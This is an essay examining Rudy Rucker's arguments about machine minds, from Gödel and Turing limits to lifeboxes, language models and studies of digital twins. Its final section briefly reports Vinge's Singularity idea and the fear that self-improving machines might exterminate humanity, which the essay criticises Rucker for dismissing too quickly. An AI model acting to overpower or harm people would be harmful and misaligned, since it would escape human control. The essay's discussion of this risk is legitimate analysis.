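Some philosophers have used Gödel's theorem to argue that people are not machines, as J. R. Lucas of Oxford did in 1961. Any machine that does arithmetic corresponds to a formal theory, and if that theory is consistent, there is a Gödel sentence the machine cannot prove. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. Lucas concluded that no machine can match a human mind.

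Rucker calls the paper "incorrect but very important" but doesn't say what is wrong with it. The usual objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already made in 1960, is that the person knows the sentence is true only if they know the theory is consistent. Nobody may be able to tell whether a theory complicated enough to describe a human mathematician is consistent. The person can prove that if the theory is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove that too.

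Rucker himself seems ambivalent. He says Turing's analysis suggests that the theorems of Gödel and Church apply to every finite logical system, including human beings. But he also says that Gödel's theorem shows human thought to be "more complex and less mechanical than anyone had ever believed". If "less mechanical" means that people can do what no machine can, he has accepted Lucas's conclusion after all.

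The two statements are consistent if "mechanical" means following a simple rule with easily foreseen results, since a Turing machine can be unmechanical in that sense. Rucker makes a similar point at the start of the chapter, arguing that people seem to act at random because the logic behind their behaviour is too complicated for simple predictions. His example is Lewis Carroll, who finished a draft of *Alice* in 1863 but complained in his diary on the last day of that year that he had done next to nothing. Rucker thinks Carroll felt ineffective because he couldn't understand where his inspiration came from. A simpler explanation, based on the diary, is that Carroll was regretting parish work he hadn't begun and bad habits he hadn't given up, and writing a children's story remedied neither.

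Even on this reading, Gödel's theorem shows only that no single theory of the right kind captures all the truths of arithmetic, not that thought is complex. To conclude anything about human thought from it, we would also need to know which of those truths people can discover, which the theorem doesn't establish.

### From unpredictability to freedom

Rucker ends the chapter by calling these limits a cause for joy. He writes that the world is more complicated than any finite set of rules, so "there's no telling what you'll think of next" and his readers are free to start a new life at any time.

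Turing's theorem doesn't support this step. It rules out a single method that predicts every program, but any particular program may be easy to predict. Rucker grants this when he says he knows his word processor will copy a page within seconds, whatever is on it. The theorem also concerns what a program will do given unlimited time. One can always find out what a program does in its first million steps by running it for a million steps, and a question about what a person will do by next Tuesday has a time limit too.

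His count of brain states makes the difficulty worse. A machine with only three billion on-off switches and no other memory has 2^(3×10^9) overall states. If it follows fixed rules and takes more steps than that without stopping, it must have repeated a state. Each state always leads to the same next state, so the machine will loop forever. Counting steps would therefore solve the halting problem for this machine, although the count could take far longer than the age of the universe. The argument would fail if the machine had endless paper to use as extra memory, but a person can use only a finite amount in a lifetime. People can also be hard to predict because we don't know what new input they will receive from the world, but that has nothing to do with Turing's theorem.

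In the last chapter, Rucker discusses an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram that would support his argument better. Wolfram calls a computation irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its result than to carry it out. If brains work like this, nobody could predict a person's decisions without simulating the brain in comparable detail. But Wolfram only suspected that many physical processes are irreducible, and Turing's theorem doesn't show that brains are among them.

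Even a proof that brains are irreducible wouldn't settle whether people are free, because being unpredictable is different from being free. Nobody can say offhand what the trillionth digit of pi is, but a program that computes it has no choice about the answer. Conversely, a friend can be completely reliable about returning borrowed money and still do it freely. Irreducibility could explain why people feel free, whether or not they are, since nobody would know their own decision much before making it. That would fit Rucker's earlier remark that free will is one of the feelings that belong to the inside of a life.

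### The book's last word

Near the end, Rucker says one can argue convincingly that each person is a universal computer, and extend the argument to trees, atoms and galaxies. A pond also processes information, because it turns a thrown stone into ripples. If so, calling a mind an information processor doesn't distinguish it from a pond. The book's best candidate for what does is Bennett's logical depth, which is meant to separate living things from crystals and gases. Rucker briefly applies it to the mind, suggesting that everything a person knows might follow from some simple set of rules, but only after an impossibly long computation. He doesn't use depth to say what makes something a mind.

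Rucker's five closing conclusions are about the world and don't mention minds. They include the claim that the world consists of bits, "with each bit made of smaller bits". This can't be literally true, because he defined a bit as a single choice between two possibilities, which contains no smaller choices. He seems to mean cells, which he had just described as coming in levels, with a person as a cell of a society, a living cell as a cell of a person, and an atom as a cell of matter.

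He then sums up reality as an "incompressible computation" and says that we are made of it. He also thinks that the world began very simply, so its description might be short, and "incompressible" must mean that nobody can shorten the running time. This final picture includes people only as part of everything else. Rucker says that he wrote the book to see what follows "if one believes that everything is information". Without relying on that belief, he argues for finite brain states and for the limits of programs, but he gives no independent argument that having a mind consists in processing information.

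## Rucker's other writing on machine minds, from 1982 to today

Rucker had already defended the idea of machine minds in "Robots and Souls", a chapter of *Infinity and the Mind* (1982). The chapter starts from a remark by Gödel, whom Rucker met a few times in the 1970s. Gödel held that people can never turn all their mathematical intuition into a set of rules. But he thought a machine equal to that intuition might exist, and that people might discover one without being able to prove that it was equal.

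### Machines that nobody could design

To explain the remark, Rucker uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent formal theory that can handle ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. His argument has five steps:

1. Suppose a machine R can prove exactly the mathematics that people can come to know.
2. R has a finite program, so its theorems are those of some formal theory. Rucker takes this theory to be consistent because he takes human mathematical intuition to be reliable.
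3. By Gödel's theorem, R cannot prove that R is consistent.
4. R matches people, so people cannot prove it either.
5. But people know that their own intuition is consistent. If they could see that R's program was equivalent to it, they would know that R was consistent too. They can therefore never understand the program well enough to see this.

The last step is the weakest. Mathematicians have trusted intuitions that turned out to be contradictory, such as Gottlob Frege's axioms, in which Bertrand Russell found a paradox. If people can't be sure of their own consistency, they might understand every line of R's program and still be unable to prove that it is consistent. Rucker presumes that the program would be too long and subtle to understand, but length isn't the obstacle, since even standard set theory, with its short list of axioms, can't prove its own consistency.

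People could still produce a program they didn't understand by letting it evolve. Rucker imagines thousands of programs competing on tests in a laboratory, with the winners copied and the copies randomly changed. Later, robots running the most intricate programs would go to the Moon, mine materials, build more robots and mix parts of their programs in something like sexual reproduction. One of their descendants might take up mathematics. His novel *Software* is about robots of this kind.

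In a technical note to the 1982 book, Rucker also argued that nobody could name the number that encodes such a program. He called the note "definitive" in 1995 but withdrew the argument in a 2005 preface. He now said that a short "mind recipe" could specify the whole process of starting with a million random programs, testing them on a fixed library of books and films, breeding from the best, and continuing for a billion generations. If a fixed formula supplies the mutations, the recipe always produces the same machine. In the terms of *Mind Tools*, that machine would have low complexity and probably great logical depth. Rucker now answers Lucas with Putnam's objection that nobody would know the machine was consistent.

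### Consciousness as existence

Rucker concludes that an evolved robot would be conscious, as are a rock and a piece of paper. He divides a person into hardware (body and brain), software (memories, skills and habits) and consciousness. Someone with an artificial heart is still the same person, and he thinks this would also be true of someone whose brain structure had moved to silicon. Memories and opinions change all the time. That leaves the bare feeling "I am", which everyone expresses in the same words. He infers that there may be only one consciousness, and that a thing needs only to exist in order to have it.

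Two people in different places can both say "I am here," so the shared wording is poor evidence for a shared consciousness. And if rocks are conscious, we could call a robot conscious and still not know whether it can feel pain, which is one of the main things people want to know.

In their last conversation, by telephone in March 1977, Rucker asked Gödel whether a single Mind is behind the activities of the world, and Gödel said yes. Rucker then asked whether this Mind is everywhere, as opposed to being in people's brains. Gödel replied, "Of course. This is the basic mystic teaching." Rucker doesn't report asking him directly whether machines share in this Mind.

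*Mind Tools* kept the view that a person is mostly a pattern that different hardware could carry. It added ways to measure that pattern, such as counting brain states, and a way to record some of it without touching the brain, called the life box. Near the end of the book, Rucker attributed computation, rather than consciousness, to trees and atoms.

### From information to computation

That extension became the subject of a much longer book, *The Lifebox, the Seashell, and the Soul* (2005). Rucker admits there that "guys like me" had recently been telling people that everything is information. He now thinks this left something out, because information is static and computation transforms it. For him, a complete set of physical laws would only be information, and the interesting part is what happens as the laws take effect. *Mind Tools* had moved towards this view with logical depth, but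 the later book treats computation as more basic than information.

He defines a computation as any process that "obeys finitely describable rules". The process must be deterministic, but it need not stop or give an answer. He rules out "act like yourself" as a rule because it would automatically make everything a computation. He also concedes that "describable" has no exact meaning, for the same reason that the ten-word puzzle in *Mind Tools* causes trouble.

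Rucker calls the thesis that everything is a computation "universal automatism" and credits it to Wolfram. In *Gnarly Computation* (2005), a talk at MIT, he added that there could be many computations at different levels, with no master computation underneath. That view is more cautious than the end of *Mind Tools*, where the world behaves like one cellular automaton.

It is hard to say how far Rucker believes the thesis. At the start of the 2005 book, he isn't sure whether he believes it. A Library Journal review, which he quotes on the book's web page, concluded that he ultimately sees the world as beyond computation. In a later interview, Voices in AI's *A Conversation with Rudy Rucker*, he called himself "a convert".

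The book's title sets out his method, which he borrows from the philosopher Hegel, his great-great-great-grandfather. The lifebox stands for the thesis that even a mind is a computation, and the soul for the feeling that people have something no mechanical model captures. The seashell is meant to reconcile them. Some cone shells have irregular patterns of triangles that closely resemble the output of simple cellular automata, so a fixed rule can produce something that looks alive. This is a good answer to the complaint that computations are dull, but a weaker one to the objection that they have no inner life, since nobody thinks the pattern on a shell feels anything.

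### Wolfram's two principles

Wolfram sorts computations into four classes: those that die out, those that repeat, those that look random, and a class in between with complex moving patterns, which Rucker calls "gnarly". One gnarly example is Rule 110, an automaton on a single row of cells. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbours. The cell will be on unless all three are on, all three are off, or only the left neighbour is on. Rule 110 is a universal computer, even though eight bits specify the whole rule, one for each possible combination of the three cells.

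Wolfram drew his Principle of Computational Equivalence from many such cases. According to Wolfram Science, the principle is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple reach the same highest level of computational sophistication. Rucker takes this to mean that most natural processes are universal computers. *Mind Tools* had suggested the same about ponds and galaxies. Wolfram's examples give the idea more support, but they don't prove the principle, which remains a conjecture.

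A second conjecture is that most complex natural computations are what Wolfram calls irreducible and Rucker calls unpredictable. Dividing a number by two to see whether it is even is predictable, because there is a shortcut: checking the last digit. Rucker knows of no such shortcut for computing pi. His friend William Gosper had to run a powerful computer for a long time to compute more than seventeen million digits in the 1980s.

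Rucker then applies this to the mind, saying there is "no doubt" that the human mind is universal and that we should therefore expect it to be unpredictable. Both claims are open to doubt, because a brain has limited memory and a universal computer can run predictable programs.

If the conjecture does apply to minds, Rucker thinks it explains free will. His example is his retirement from teaching. He was tired of preparing lectures and wanted to write, and then the university offered a small payment to staff who left. He says these circumstances made his decision inevitable, but he couldn't have announced it on the day of the offer because he hadn't finished thinking. This develops the irreducibility argument from the end of *Mind Tools*, and it still explains only the feeling of freedom. Gödel, by contrast, had told him that free will is compatible with knowing exactly what one will do,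 because someone with complete self-knowledge wouldn't deliberately do the opposite of what they want.

The MIT talk draws a consequence for machines: a program that simulates a person could also think it had free will.

Rucker also claims that for any formal theory and any complex natural process, there are statements about the process that the theory can't decide. For a universal process, this follows from the halting problem. If a theory proved only truths and could always settle whether the process, started in a given way, would ever reach a given state, a computer could list the theory's theorems until the answer appeared. It could then decide whether any given program will stop, which is impossible. Extending the result from universal processes to weather or brains again depends on Wolfram's principle.

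### How long a mind would take to evolve

In the 2005 book, Rucker also estimates when the mind recipe might work. He supposes that a brain has a hundred trillion synapses and that each takes a thousand bytes to describe. That is more than 250 million times as many bits as he allowed in *Mind Tools*. He then imagines simulating a million such brains for a million years. To finish in one year, a computer would need to perform about 10^30 operations per second. Reaching that speed from 10^9 would take seven increases of a thousandfold each. At fifteen years per increase, that is 105 years, but Rucker says 95 and arrives at 2100.

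He doubted that chips could improve for so long, and said a better understanding of how brains grow might provide a quicker route. Elsewhere in the book he said he didn't expect electronic computers to achieve human creativity within a hundred years.

The lifebox was a more modest project. In the passages from the 2005 book that he reprinted in 2024, Rucker says the links between memories matter most because they preserve a person's typical way of jumping between thoughts. The device would answer questions by matching words, without reasoning. In *Making a Lifebox* (2016), which updates a post from 2010, he reduced the design to three parts: a store of everything the person has said or written, a fast search for relevant pieces, and rules of syntax to join them into an answer. He says he usually answers questions this way himself.

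### Mind in all matter

Rucker never quite settled whether consciousness needs a particular kind of process. In the 2005 preface to *Infinity and the Mind*, he says he had been "somewhat disingenuous" in deriving consciousness from mere existence. He now prefers the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's account, in which a brain models the world and its own body and continually represents how they affect each other. A program could do this too. The change improves his case for machines, because he can now say what a conscious machine would have to do that a rock does not.

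But he soon returned to the broader view. In *Can Robots See God?*, an essay for the website Edge, Rucker says that two facing mirrors already have a kind of endless self-awareness, and that any physical object must be as capable of enlightenment as any other. He also says he once hoped to prove that no program could emulate a human mind, but changed his mind after becoming a computer scientist in Silicon Valley. He must have changed it earlier, since "Robots and Souls" appeared four years before he moved there.

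In lecture slides for Kyoto University, Rucker (2007) defines life as gnarly computation plus memory and asks whether a fluttering flag is alive. The flag's motion is complex enough, but it seems to keep no record of its past. Rucker suggests that the One Mind remembers for it. If so, every object meets the memory requirement, which then no longer separates living things from nonliving ones.

### Language models and the lifebox

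Chatbots learned to converse fluently without simulating a million years of evolution. Rucker discussed them in December 2023 in *The Roaring Twenties*, a dialogue with John Walker, a founder of the software company Autodesk. Walker explained that a language model repeatedly picks a likely next piece of text, using weights learned from an enormous collection of writing. He suggested that much of human thought might work similarly.

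Rucker was interested in "temperature", the setting that controls how often the model picks a continuation other than the most likely one. He had hoped a higher temperature would make the answers wittier. Walker asked ChatGPT for the meaning of life at several settings. At 0 it gave a bland paragraph about personal beliefs, at 1.5 the grammar was starting to fail, and at 2 the answer was gibberish. Rucker concluded that adjusting one setting isn't enough to produce genius.

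Walker had also made two chatbots from his own books in under an hour. He said this modified the model's weights, but attaching a book to a chatbot in this way only adds the text to the model's input and doesn't change the weights. His chatbots were therefore quite close to Rucker's 2016 design, with a language model in place of the syntax rules.

A month later, in his essay on software immortality, Rucker said that language models had not yet produced a lifebox that talks like its owner. He also proposed training a network directly on everything a person had written or said, which would make the interviews unnecessary. In a June 2026 interview, *New AI, Writer Bots, What is Reality?*, he said he considered Turing's imitation game solved. He had long failed to see how anyone could create the links inside a lifebox, he said, and neural networks were the method.

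He had also given ChatGPT the first half of a chapter of his own fiction and asked it to write the rest in his style. It invented characters, a device and a twist, and he thought the result was "damn good" but not good enough to use. Rucker (2024) posted a continuation that seems to come from the same trial. Its narrator looks down at a rainy city and calls it "a Rudy Rucker dreamscape", which is more like a label for his style than an example of it. We can learn little from the trial about the models of late 2026. Rucker doubts that current ones could convincingly turn a life into science fiction as he does, but says he hasn't tried.

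Rucker thinks he still has an edge because of his life experience and because he has a living body and feelings about the world around it. He admits that a lifebox could hold much of the experience. The second reason is a change from *Mind Tools*, where the hardware was "almost incidental". He says bodies get a "buzz" from the physical universe, but he also calls his quantum vocabulary a buzzword that adds class. He gives no reason why a machine with sensors and limbs couldn't have the same advantage.

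In the same interview, Rucker says everything is conscious, which would include language models. He doesn't say that they lack minds, but he doesn't credit them with any special kind of awareness either.

### Experiments that imitate particular people

Researchers have since tested something close to the 1987 life box. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each on their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a standard social survey as that person would. The model chose the person's answer about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as they were. Models given only facts such as age, sex and race were 71%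 as accurate as the participants.

Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built "digital twins" of survey participants from detailed records of their earlier answers, then compared the twins with the people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2. The records helped show how people differed from one another but did little to predict anyone's exact answer.

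The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. If nine people in ten give the same answer to a question, a model that always gives that answer will be right 90% of the time without distinguishing between people, but this won't raise its correlation score. The tasks also differed, and Park's agents did worse on economic games than on the survey.

Neither experiment tested the life box's main purpose, telling grandchildren about their grandparent's life. Someone can predict a man's politics without knowing about the baseball game he saw at fourteen. A language model may invent such a game, whereas the 1987 device would only have repeated what its owner told it. Even perfect answers would reproduce only a person's outward behavior. Alexey Turchin, who has published a language-model imitation of himself, lists as one of its limits that its knowledge stops on the day he made it. He calls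 it a "sideload" and says it is neither a copy of him nor digital immortality.

### What he says about danger

Rucker has written little about the risks of AI. In the 2005 book, he grants that nobody could prove an evolved mind will never start behaving unreasonably. He says this shouldn't make robots seem dangerous, because we can't prove it about our relatives either. But a relative who stops making sense is one person among many of roughly equal power. The comparison is much less reassuring for a program that runs in millions of copies or is far more capable than the people around it.

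Rucker does discuss such programs in the same chapter, when he describes the "Singularity" proposed by the writer and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, in which machines as clever as people design cleverer ones and start a chain reaction. Rucker calls Vinge's own analysis sober. He mentions the fear that the machines might exterminate humanity, but lists it with hopes of immortality and faster-than-light travel as an example of people's old habit of predicting the end of the world. He doesn't examine how likely extermination is.

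In the 2026 interview, Rucker says his big fear is that President Trump might start a nuclear war. He expects AI to take work from writers of predictable prose and says companies owe money for using pirated books, but he is happy for models to learn from his books. His novel *Juicy Ghosts* imagines one abuse of the lifebox, in which a company makes stored people work to pay their rent.

He also says that nobody will ever know how a large neural network works in detail, and that this is "not a bad thing", because Gödel, Turing and Tarski showed that it has to be so. The theorems don't prove that much, here or in his argument about freedom in *Mind Tools*, and researchers may still learn a good deal about how a particular network works.
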